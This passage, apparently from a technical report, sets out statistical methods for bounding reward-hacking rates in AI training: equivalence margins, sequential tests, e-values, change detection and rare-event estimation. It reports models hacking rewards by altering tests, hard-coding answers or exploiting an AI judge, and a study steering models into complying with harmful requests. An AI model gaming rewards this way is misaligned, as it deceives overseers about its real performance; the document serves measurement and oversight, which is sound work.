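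Lakens points out that a result can be statistically significant, equivalent, both or neither. The comparison of 0 and 3 hacks is neither at a margin of half a point, so it is undetermined: it shows neither a difference nor the absence of a material one. *NOLLI* (2026) has examples of both. It tested language models on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Twelve models scored equivalently in the two languages, although four of them showed a statistically significant gap of up to 4.8 points. With a 10-point margin for hack rates, a model could go from 1 percent to almost 11 percent and still be within the margin.

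### How many cases a comparison takes

The approximate sample size for a non-inferiority test is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_new(1 − p_new) + p_ref(1 − p_ref)] / (m − d)²

where the rates and d are now the true values that the tester expects. The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.842 to 80 percent power. An equivalence test must succeed on both sides. If the true rates are equal, each side can fail only 10 percent of the time, so 1.282 replaces 0.842.

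The table uses a reference rate of 1 percent and, except in the last row, a margin of half a percentage point.

| What the tester wants to show | New model's true rate | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| No worse by the margin | 1% | 4,897 |
| Equivalent within the margin | 1% | 6,783 |
| No worse by the margin | 1.25% | 22,004 |
| No worse by the margin | 0.5% | 920 |
| Lower than the reference | 0.5% | 3,679 |

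At the regulators' 2.5 percent level, the first requirement rises to 6,217 cases.

The last row is an ordinary one-sided test for a reduction. Kaur describes a 50 percent reduction as the improvement safety reports most commonly claim, and detecting one here takes about 3,700 cases per model. Showing that two equal rates differ by less than half a percentage point takes more cases, even though the formula uses the same gap, because a rate of 1 percent produces more random variation than a rate of 0.5 percent.

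If the new model's true hack rate is half the reference rate, about 920 cases are enough to show that it is no worse. If its rate is slightly higher than the reference but still within the margin, the number of cases needed can become impractical. For example, a true increase of a quarter of a point is only another quarter of a point below the margin, and the test then needs 22,000 cases per model.

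### Choosing the margin

A margin can be absolute, such as half a percentage point, or relative, such as half the reference rate. These two margins are equal when the reference rate is 1 percent. At a reference rate of 0.1 percent, the absolute margin would allow a hack rate almost six times the reference, while the relative margin would shrink to 0.05 points and require about 49,400 cases per model. A relative margin is impossible to meet if the reference rate is zero, because the margin is then zero too.

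The FDA faced this choice with drugs that dissolve clots after heart attacks. Past trials showed that an established drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The agency decided that a replacement could lose at most half of that benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. But death rates were falling as care improved, so the same drug would save fewer lives per hundred patients and a fixed margin would become too lenient. For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA used the ratio of death rates instead. Developers whose hack rates are falling would need to tighten an absolute margin for the same reason.

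The closest medical parallel to a hack rate is the rate of a side effect. FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness, but EMA's also covers trials meant to show that a treatment does not unacceptably increase the risk of a side effect. EMA asks for a margin based on how much extra risk is acceptable, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives where clinical evidence is sparse. A developer benefits from a wide margin, so people who would be harmed by a hack, such as customers, should have a say in it.

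Lakens and EMA disagree about what to do when nobody can say how large a difference matters. Lakens proposes that psychologists use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. EMA rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says researchers should admit when a feasible trial cannot meet the expected standard. EMA's rule is better suited to reward hacking. With 500 cases per model and hack rates of 1 percent, the smallest margin with 80 percent power is about 1.6 points. Under Lakens's proposal, a developer could therefore justify a rise from 1 to 2.5 percent on the grounds that it had tested only 500 cases per model.

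The tester must also fix the margin before seeing the data. In the comparison of 0 and 3 hacks, the 90 percent interval ends at 1.49 points, so a developer who saw the results first could declare a margin of 1.5 points and pass. Even a small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error and found five pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. The FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority unless the margin was fixed before the results were known.

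A developer who set no margin in advance can still report the largest increase compatible with the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from demonstrations of equivalence. For the 0 and 3 hacks, the developer could report that the data rule out an increase of 1.5 points or more, and let readers judge whether that is good enough.

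Few AI evaluations use these tests, and apparently none has applied them to reward hacking. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Some other evaluations do justify their margins. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows 5 points between models in the same performance group because the gap between that group and another is 30 to 48 points. These are reasonable grounds for calling a difference in scores negligible, but a margin for reward hacking would have to reflect the harm that extra hacks could do.

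### Small increases that add up

A model that passes becomes the natural reference for the next one, so permitted increases can accumulate. With a margin of half a percentage point, five successive models could raise the hack rate from 1 percent to nearly 3.5 percent, even though each stayed within the margin when compared with the model before it.

Drug regulators call this problem biocreep. The margin may stay the same while the reference drug gets worse, until a drug no better than a placebo could win approval. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked for biocreep among drugs that the FDA had approved on non-inferiority evidence and found no evidence of it, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non-inferiority studies* (2010). GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) gives margins of 5 to 20 percent for the trials behind those approvals.

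Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of ten non-inferiority trials in which a successful new drug could become the comparator for the next trial. Biocreep was rare unless a drug's effect changed between trials, for example because fewer of the patients could benefit from it.

With 4,897 cases per model, a successor whose hack rate is half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's passes about 5 percent of the time, and one whose rate is a quarter of a point higher passes about a third of the time. A long series of such increases is therefore unlikely to pass if every test is sound and each model gets only one attempt. But smaller increases pass more easily, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its bounds do not limit how far increases could accumulate.

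The simplest protection is to compare every new model with the same original reference and also set an absolute ceiling on the hack rate. The developer should rerun the original model on the current tasks with the current detector, because its old hack rate may no longer apply if either has changed. Such a change is the condition under which biocreep appeared in the simulations.

### Running both models on the same tasks

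Many models cheat on certain tasks, for instance because the tests reject valid answers. If the two models get different tasks, one may get more of these by chance. Giving both models the same tasks removes this source of error.

The comparison then depends only on tasks where exactly one of the models hacks. If q is the share of such tasks and the true rates are equal, a non-inferiority test with 80 percent power needs

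n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²

Suppose again that both models hack on 1 percent of tasks and the margin is half a percentage point. If the models hack independently of each other, q is 1.98 percent and the formula gives 4,897 tasks, so pairing does not reduce the number needed. If half of each model's hacks fall on tasks the other also hacks, q is 1 percent and the requirement drops to 2,474 tasks.

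Singh measured how often compressed models disagree with their originals on individual test questions. Across 1,707 comparisons, pairing results by question typically reduced the required sample to about a quarter. But Singh's sample sizes for equivalence are too small, because the formula uses 0.842 where Lakens's would use 1.282. In one example, two compressed versions of a model disagreed on 17.66 percent of questions, and Singh calculated that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. A sample of that size gives about 60 percent power, and reaching 80 percent takes 3,781 questions.

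The same study shows why comparing two models may not be enough to compare the recipes that produced them. Singh compressed models by two methods, repeating each with five different samples of calibration data. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample could reverse which method scored higher. The ranking of two training recipes could likewise reverse when the developer repeats them with new random seeds, no matter how many tasks both models are tested on.

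*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of McNemar's test for detecting a difference between two models run on the same tasks. If neither model is worse, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Three tasks that only the new model hacks, and none that only the old one hacks, give a one-sided p of 1/8. This result doesn't establish a difference, but as with Fisher's test, it doesn't show that there is none.

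Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping test questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since running them adds little information. A developer could likewise drop tasks that offer no way to cheat, but would then have to adjust the margin. Removing half the tasks this way doubles both hack rates, so a margin of half a point becomes a full point.

Pairing requires records that link each result to its task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 individual cases but had not linked them across the conditions it compared. Its equivalence test therefore used the averages of three runs, and the paper acknowledges that a test on the paired cases would have been stronger.

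### When hacks are too rare for the formulas

The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which works well when each sample contains dozens of hacks but can fail badly when the counts are near zero. If neither model hacks in ten cases, the estimated standard error is zero, and the new model passes however small the margin is. If the new model hacks 3 times and the reference 0 times in 500 cases each, the approximation puts the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the difference at 1.3 points, while the score method puts it at 1.7.

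Sample-size calculations become unreliable too. If both true rates are 0.1 percent and the margin is half a percentage point, the formula gives only 495 cases per model. Each sample would contain half a hack on average. A new model with a rate of 0.6 percent, exactly at the margin, would pass about 11 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

No sound test at the 5 percent level could pass a model on so few cases. If the reference model never hacks, showing that the difference is below half a percentage point requires showing that the new model's rate is below 0.5 percent, which takes 598 cases with no hacks. Exact methods avoid this problem by calculating the probability of every possible pair of counts. Whatever the reference rate is, the tester can then choose a rule that passes a model at most 5 percent of the time when its hack rate exceeds the reference rate by exactly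 the margin.

Low counts can also mean that the detector misses hacks, which makes two models look more alike. If the true rates are 2 percent and 1 percent and the detector catches half the hacks in each, the measured rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, so the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to half a point. EMA calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity", and warns that a trial without it is more likely to falsely find non-inferiority. A superiority test does not have this risk, because an insensitive trial tends to miss a real benefit.

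The non-inferiority test can be checked directly with a positive control, a model known to exceed the reference hack rate by more than the margin. This model should fail the test, and if it passes, every other pass is in doubt. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* ran a similar check on a design outside the group it had found equivalent, and its test correctly distinguished that design from the others.

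## Testing repeatedly during a run and after fixes

A fixed-sample test assumes that testers choose a sample size, collect every case and analyse the results once. They can rarely do this during training, because transcripts arrive over days or weeks and reviewers check them as they come in. Reviewers may stop when the results look good, extend the sample when they don't, or repair an environment and start again. Some of these choices raise the risk of wrongly passing a run well above the intended 5 percent.

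### When an early look does harm

In a 1974 note for doctors, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times raises a 5 percent false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). A stricter cutoff of 1.07 percent for each of the ten tests brings the overall rate back to 5 percent. If there is no limit on the number of tests, someone who watches a p-value continuously will eventually see a significant result even if there is no effect (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

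Checking results during a run makes a false pass more likely only if it gives the model an extra chance to pass. A model has only one chance to pass the zero-hack test, because the first 299 cases must all be clean. Reviewers can therefore read each transcript as it arrives and stop at the first hack, and a model with a hack rate of 1 percent will still pass just under 5 percent of the time.

That protection disappears if the tester carries on after a hack. Extending the sample from 299 cases to 473 after one hack raises the chance of passing a model at the limit from 5 to 7.6 percent. If the tester keeps extending the sample after each further hack, to 628 cases after the second and eventually to 1,049 after the fifth, the chance reaches about 13 percent. A tester who restarts the count after every hack and waits for 299 clean cases in a row will always pass the model eventually. At a hack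 rate of 1 percent, such a streak takes about 1,900 cases on average.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid test by the chance that it *ever* certifies an unsafe system, and warns that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own error calculation. The paper studies AI agents attempting dangerous tasks with many steps, but its mathematics also covers a single rate. In that case, no valid procedure can rule out a rate above 1 percent at 95 percent confidence with fewer than 298.07 clean cases on average, whatever its stopping rule. The 299-case test is therefore as short as a clean test can be. Sequential methods instead save effort by dealing better with models that hack occasionally.

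### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the best-known method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It compares two rates and decides after each case whether to pass the model, fail it or continue. Take 1 percent as the unacceptable rate, 0.1 percent as the acceptable one, and a 5 percent risk of each kind of mistake. The test then works as follows:

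1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1, comparing a hack rate of 1 percent with one of 0.1 percent.
2. After a clean case, multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After a hack, multiply it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.
3. Pass the model if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Fail it if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. Otherwise, test another case.

If every case is clean, the model passes when

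n ≥ ln(19) / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.9444 / 0.00905 = 325.4

so the test stops at case 326. Each hack postpones a pass by about 255 cases.

| Hacks so far | Model passes at case | Model fails if the latest hack came by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | cannot fail on one hack |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

*Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, gives a hardware example. A device can pass after 20 units at the earliest, if all of them survive, and can fail after four at the earliest, if all of them break.

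Wald's thresholds are approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) explains that they guarantee the two actual risks add up to no more than the two intended ones, so one of them can exceed its target. In the example here, a model with a hack rate of 1 percent passes 5.1 percent of the time, which is 0.1 points above the target, and a model with a rate of 0.1 percent fails 2.3 percent of the time. A tester who cannot accept that excess can wait until the ratio reaches 1/20, which takes 332 clean cases.

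The SPRT needs 326 clean cases to pass a model, compared with 299 for the fixed test, but the 299-case test fails a model with a hack rate of 0.1 percent about 26 percent of the time. A fixed test that keeps the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a model both below 5 percent needs 628 cases and allows two hacks. Compared with that test, the SPRT needs a third fewer cases at a true hack rate of 0.1 percent, about 415 on average, and almost half fewer if the model never hacks, 326.

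Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) gives "the same guarantees" with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when a model truly lacks a dangerous capability. That saving must be relative to a fixed plan that controls both risks, like the 628-case plan, because the zero-hack test already uses the minimum of 299 clean cases. A developer who cut the zero-hack test by 40 percent would stop after about 180 clean cases, which only rule out rates above 1.7 percent.

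The SPRT is slowest when the true rate lies between the two it compares. At a true rate of 0.39 percent, it takes about 530 cases on average, and roughly a quarter of tests are still undecided at case 628. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006), a standard for factory inspection, therefore sets a maximum sample size and includes its effect in the stated risks. It also forbids inspectors from changing plans midway. ISO recommends sequential plans only when inspecting each item is expensive compared with the overhead. This is probably true of transcripts that experts must read, but a fixed sample may be quicker if a developer can run thousands of test tasks in parallel overnight.

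### Alpha spending

Testers who want to look at the results only a few times can divide the 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a model among those looks. Statisticians call this alpha spending, after the usual symbol for the risk. For example, a tester who assigns half the risk to a first look that allows no hacks needs 368 cases, since 0.99^368 is just under 2.5 percent. If those cases contain exactly one hack, the tester continues to 497 cases in total and passes the model if no second hack appears. At a hack rate of 1 percent, the total risk is 4.99 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the improvised extension from 299 to 473 cases.

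A model with a hack rate of 0.1 percent passes this two-stage test 92 percent of the time, as often as it passes a fixed test that allows one hack in 473 cases. It passes at the first look 69 percent of the time.

Clinical trials use more elaborate methods for repeated testing. The O'Brien-Fleming boundaries of 1979 require very strong evidence at early looks. In 1983, Lan and DeMets let researchers choose when to look during the trial, as long as they had decided in advance how quickly to use up the allowed false-positive rate. Gluud and Thorlund report that American and European regulators endorsed such designs in 1998, but also cite evidence that many trials still handle interim looks loosely.

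### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

Some newer methods need no schedule. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them through betting. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets, case by case, against the claim that the hack rate is at least 1 percent. The odds are set so that the sceptic does not gain money on average if the claim is true. The sceptic's wealth is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against the claim that averages at most 1 if the claim is true, and the record of that wealth over time is an *e-process*. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 dollars to 1/20, or 5 percent. The tester can therefore look after every case, stop for any reason, and reject the claim if the wealth reaches 20 dollars.

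The earlier tests are special cases. A sceptic who bets that the true rate is 0.1 percent multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99 after each clean case and loses nine-tenths of it after a hack. This is the SPRT with its likelihood ratio inverted, and the stake reaches 20 dollars after 332 clean cases. A bolder sceptic bets that the rate is zero. The stake then grows by a factor of 1/0.99 per clean case, reaches 20 dollars after 299 cases, and falls to zero at the first hack.

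A *confidence sequence* does the same for upper bounds. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate at any one sample size. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, there is a 95 percent chance that the intervals at *every* sample size all contain the true rate (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026). *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences whose widths shrink to zero as data accumulate.

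This flexibility makes the bounds wider. One standard construction spreads the sceptic's money over all possible hack rates, with extra weight near zero and 100 percent. After 299 clean cases its upper bound is 2.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for the fixed test, and it needs about 680 clean cases to reach 1 percent. In return, the developer can publish an updated bound after every batch of transcripts, and all the bounds hold simultaneously. If the only aim is to rule out 1 percent, a bet aimed at that rate needs far fewer clean cases. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid e-process with a badly chosen boundary can have no power.

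E-processes also allow testers to choose each case in light of earlier results, as people do when hunting for failures. Zhou and colleagues designed such tests for AI audits and sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Ruling out rare hacks takes more, because after 20 clean cases even the largest possible bet against a 1 percent hack rate has grown by only 22 percent. Choosing cases this way also changes what a pass means, since an auditor who seeks out difficult cases is not sampling the run. Zhou and colleagues treat a pass as evidence that this auditor's strategy will not find a failure, and as evidence about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists.

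### Finding a hack, fixing it and testing again

Deng and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers identify hacks, intervene to prevent them and watch for new ones. They cite reports that exploits have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them. A patch closes the loophole that someone noticed, but the model may already have other hacks or may learn them as training continues.

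Suppose each patch leaves the hack rate at 1 percent, and the developer runs a fresh 299-case test after each one. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40 percent, the same as for ten environments tested once each. A developer who reported only the clean test would seem to have strong evidence, so readers also need to know about the other nine tests.

If a developer keeps patching until a version passes, the chance that a bad version passes by luck grows with every attempt. Each patch creates a new system, so allowing each test its own 5 percent risk is correct for any single version, but not for the whole procedure. The developer can keep the total risk within 5 percent through alpha spending, which allots half of it to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, however many attempts follow. Ruling out a 1 percent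 rate then takes 368 clean cases on the first attempt, 437 on the second, 505 on the third and 988 on the tenth. Each extra attempt adds about 69 cases, which is a small burden compared with the harm of an unreliable pass.

Clean cases collected before a fix don't count toward the bound for the patched system. If a model produces 250 clean cases, and the developer then changes the environment and collects 49 more, only those 49 apply, and they give an upper bound of 5.9 percent on the patched system's hack rate. Carrying an e-value across the patch does not solve this. If the combined e-value reaches 20, it shows that at least one version had a hack rate below 1 percent, but that version may not be the latest.

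Which earlier results still apply after a repair depends on the claim. If a developer repairs a test environment without retraining the model, earlier results from unchanged environments still describe that model. If the repair happens during training, as it does in real runs, it may change every later update. For a claim about the whole run, the episodes before the repair still count. The new sample should include new tasks. Rerunning the tasks that exposed the hack shows whether the repair works on them, but provides little evidence about how often the model hacks elsewhere.

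### A hack rate that changes during the run

Even without patches, a model changes during a run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model with an AI judge that gave a bonus for a chosen flaw, such as self-praise or a favoured word. Hacking took hold in six of eight settings, at training steps ranging from 68 to 478, so a review of only the first 60 steps would have missed it in all six.

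A random sample from the whole run bounds the average hack rate, but the average can hide a late surge. If a run has no hacks in its first 95 percent of episodes and a 20 percent hack rate in the last 5 percent, the average is 1 percent. A sample of 299 random episodes would then be entirely clean about 5 percent of the time, just as if the hacks were spread evenly. Only about 15 of those episodes would come from the last 5 percent of the run, the part most like the finished model, and 15 clean episodes give an upper bound of 18 percent on the hack rate there.

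Reviewers can divide the run into windows and bound the reward hacking rate in each one separately. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent in a single window takes 299 clean cases. Ruling it out in all 20 windows at once, with a 5 percent risk of error overall, takes 597 clean cases in each. Shorter windows show more precisely when the rate changed, but they contain fewer episodes, and a window that includes the change averages the rates before and after it.

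Change detection suits reviewers who mainly want a prompt warning. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It uses the same logarithms as the SPRT, but never lets the score fall below zero, so a long clean stretch cannot build up credit that would mask a later rise:

- after a hack, new score = old score + 2.303
- after a clean case, new score = old score − 0.00905, or zero if that is negative

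The reviewer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, one hack does not trigger an alarm, but a second within about 177 cases of the first does. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. The figures below are averages for a hack rate that starts at 0.1 percent and jumps to 1 percent.

| Threshold | Cases between false alarms | Cases from the jump to the alarm |
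|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,100 | 220 |
| 4 | 13,800 | 270 |
| 4.5 | 29,200 | 320 |

In a run with 59,000 episodes and a steady hack rate of 0.1 percent, a reviewer who checked every episode would get about eight false alarms at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. The chart's settings must also account for the detector's false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of clean transcripts and nobody checks the flags, the apparent hack rate starts at 1 percent and this chart would give false alarms constantly.

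The estimated date of a change also depends on the rule used to detect it. Wang and colleagues smoothed two signals, the extra reward from the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the flaw, and dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both crossed their thresholds. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, the date moved only from step 91 to step 95 in one run, but from step 301 to step 443 in another, where the model learned the flaw slowly.

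They then gave several AI detectors the training logs without the bonus scores. Their own detection agent found all six onsets and was off by 20 steps on average. A coding agent running Claude Opus placed one onset at step 121 when the reference was 301, and one running Claude Sonnet placed another at step 218 when the reference was 116. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often these detectors would raise an alarm in a clean run. Late detection also gives the flaw time to become more common, since its frequency rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of onset in all but one of the runs.

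### Many kinds of hack at once

A review may check for many kinds of hack, such as altered tests, hard-coded answers and leaked solutions. Whether it needs a correction for multiple comparisons depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If 299 random transcripts contain no hack of any kind, the developer can conclude without a correction that the total hack rate, and therefore the rate of each kind, is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

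The difficulty arises when some kinds of reward hacking turn up and the developer wants to show that the rest are below the limit. The Bonferroni correction works here as it did for separate environments, however the kinds are related, and again requires 528 clean cases for ten kinds. *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives* (2025) shows that dividing the error rate this way also covers conclusions that a kind is above the limit. A developer can sort every kind into "below the limit", "above the limit" and "undecided" with at most a 5 percent chance of any wrong verdict, because only one of the two definite verdicts can be wrong for each kind.

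Hochberg's procedure demands less. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses it to decide which computations a machine can handle. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k, out of m tests, for which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 / (m − k + 1)

Hochberg's procedure compares the largest p-value with 5 percent, the second largest with 2.5 percent (5/2), the third largest with 1.67 percent (5/3), and so on. Once a p-value meets its threshold, that test and every test with a smaller p-value pass. Suppose a developer uses the procedure to test whether the reward hacking rate is below 1 percent in each of ten environments, with separate samples. If all ten samples are clean, 299 cases in each are enough, because the largest p-value only has to be below 5 percent. If one environment fails, the other nine need 368 clean cases each, and if two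 fail, the other eight need 408.

The procedure requires tests that are independent or tend to err together. Tests on separate samples from separate environments can meet that condition. Tests for different kinds of hack in the same transcripts may not. If reviewers give each transcript a single label, more hacks of one kind leave slightly fewer transcripts that can be labeled as another. Bonferroni is the safer choice for those tests. Any correction also limits the risk only within the family of tests it covers. A developer who controls the risk at 5 percent across environments, and again at 5 percent across kinds of hack, has up to a 10 percent chance of at least one false pass across both sets.

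## Estimating hack rates too small to observe

A model that hacks once in a million episodes would hack about a thousand times in a billion uses. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about three million episodes without a hack. Several methods can estimate rates this small from far fewer episodes, but each relies on an assumption about how hacks arise.

### The limit of ordinary testing

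*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same problem for flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy failing at that rate would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years.

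Repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement does not make it practical to establish a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Common faults turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Loopholes in a training environment probably follow a similar pattern.

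Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a tester considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand and then sees no failure in t0 hours, the result is

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t0 / (t0 + t)

Almost the same formula applies to episodes. After 10,000 clean episodes, the next 10,000 have an even chance of all being clean too, but the next million have only a 1 percent chance.

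A tester with stronger prior evidence can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the tester wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours. To conclude this, the tester must have put that chance at 46 percent before the test began. A good record for the development method could justify such confidence, but records are short. If ten earlier products all met the standard and the tester knew nothing else about the method, the eleventh would have an 11/12 chance (92 percent) of meeting it.

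In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini later pointed out that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all software. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then about the "test oracle", the means of checking whether each output is correct, which for reward hacking is the detector.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws transcripts from a modified model that hacks more often and weights each hack by how much less likely the original model was to produce that transcript:

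estimated hack rate = (1/n) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and modified models produce transcript x, and h(x) is 1 if x contains a hack and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model opens the grader's files in 0.1 percent of episodes and hacks in 10 percent of those, so its hack rate is 0.01 percent. A tester makes the model open the files in half of all episodes but changes nothing else about its behaviour. In 1,000 episodes, the model opens the files in about 500 and hacks in about 50. Each hack has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated hack rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01 percent, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 episodes to reach the same precision.

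The saving depends on knowing how the model hacks. If it hacks in another 0.01 percent of episodes without opening the files, the true rate is 0.02 percent. About 95 percent of tests of this size would include none of these other hacks and give an estimate of roughly half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the other 5 percent, a single such hack would have a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to around 0.21 percent.

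A clean result is even weaker evidence. If the modified model produces no hacks in 1,000 episodes, the upper bound on its hack rate is 0.3 percent. Some transcripts have a weight of 2, so the bound for the original model is 0.6 percent, twice what 1,000 clean episodes from the original model would give. A tester can use the smaller weight, which lowers the bound to 0.0006 percent, only if they can show that every hack begins with opening the files.

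Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a particular token (a fragment of text) the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Two forms of importance sampling did best. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations came second, though one of them was barely better than always giving the same estimate. The experiments covered only single tokens in tiny models, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

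In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to whole answers. They made models less safe by adding a vector to their internal activations (steering), and searched for the settings that gave the most precise estimates. Of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

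That comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, so it could not check the smallest estimates. One such estimate put the chance of Microsoft's Phi-4 complying with a certain request at 5 in a trillion. Another AI model then reworded the request without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the estimate rose to 0.15 percent. A tiny hack rate measured on a fixed set of prompts could rise just as sharply if the prompts were reworded.

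### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If every hack must pass through levels 1 to K in order, then

hack rate = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level K | level K − 1)

Suppose a model opens the grader's files in 2 percent of episodes, changes a test in 1 percent of those, and gets a higher score from the change in 5 percent of those. The overall hack rate is one in 100,000. A tester runs 1,000 episodes and saves the roughly 20 that open the files. The tester then runs 1,000 continuations from copies of those 20, and about 10 change a test. Another 1,000 continuations from those 10 yield about 50 successful hacks. Multiplying the three observed fractions gives an estimate of about one in 100,000 from 3,000 partial episodes.

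The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far too low. Everything after the first stage descends from 20 saved episodes, and running more continuations does not add to them. If one unusual way of opening the files leads to most of the hacks, those 20 episodes may not include it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations of the small models that Wu and Hilton had used. They defined the levels by how close the target token came to being the model's top choice. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of exactly zero. Splitting avoided most of these failures and came closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied widely from token to token and included some severe underestimates.

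The best extrapolation method from the earlier study tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It did better than splitting when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, but generally did worse when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. A developer claiming that hacks are rare should prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

### Inferring a multi-step risk from clean tests of its steps

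Splitting needs at least a few successes at every stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what follows when there are none. Their example has four steps, each tested ten times from a prepared starting point without a success. They want 97.5 percent confidence that an agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing all four. The answer depends on what a failure costs the agent:

| After a failed step | Step attempts the record can cover |
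|---|---|
| The agent starts again from step one | 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| The agent keeps its progress | 10 |

The calculation starts from the step success rates that could still have produced 40 failures. In the worst case, all four steps have the same success rate p, and solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 gives p = 8.8 percent. The probability of passing all four steps in a row is then p^4, or 0.006 percent, whereas 40 clean trials of the whole task would only bound it at 8.8 percent. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, a run of four successes can begin at any of B − 3 points in B attempts. The probability of at least one such run is therefore at most (B − 3) × p^4, which stays below 1 percent up to B = 169. An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them.

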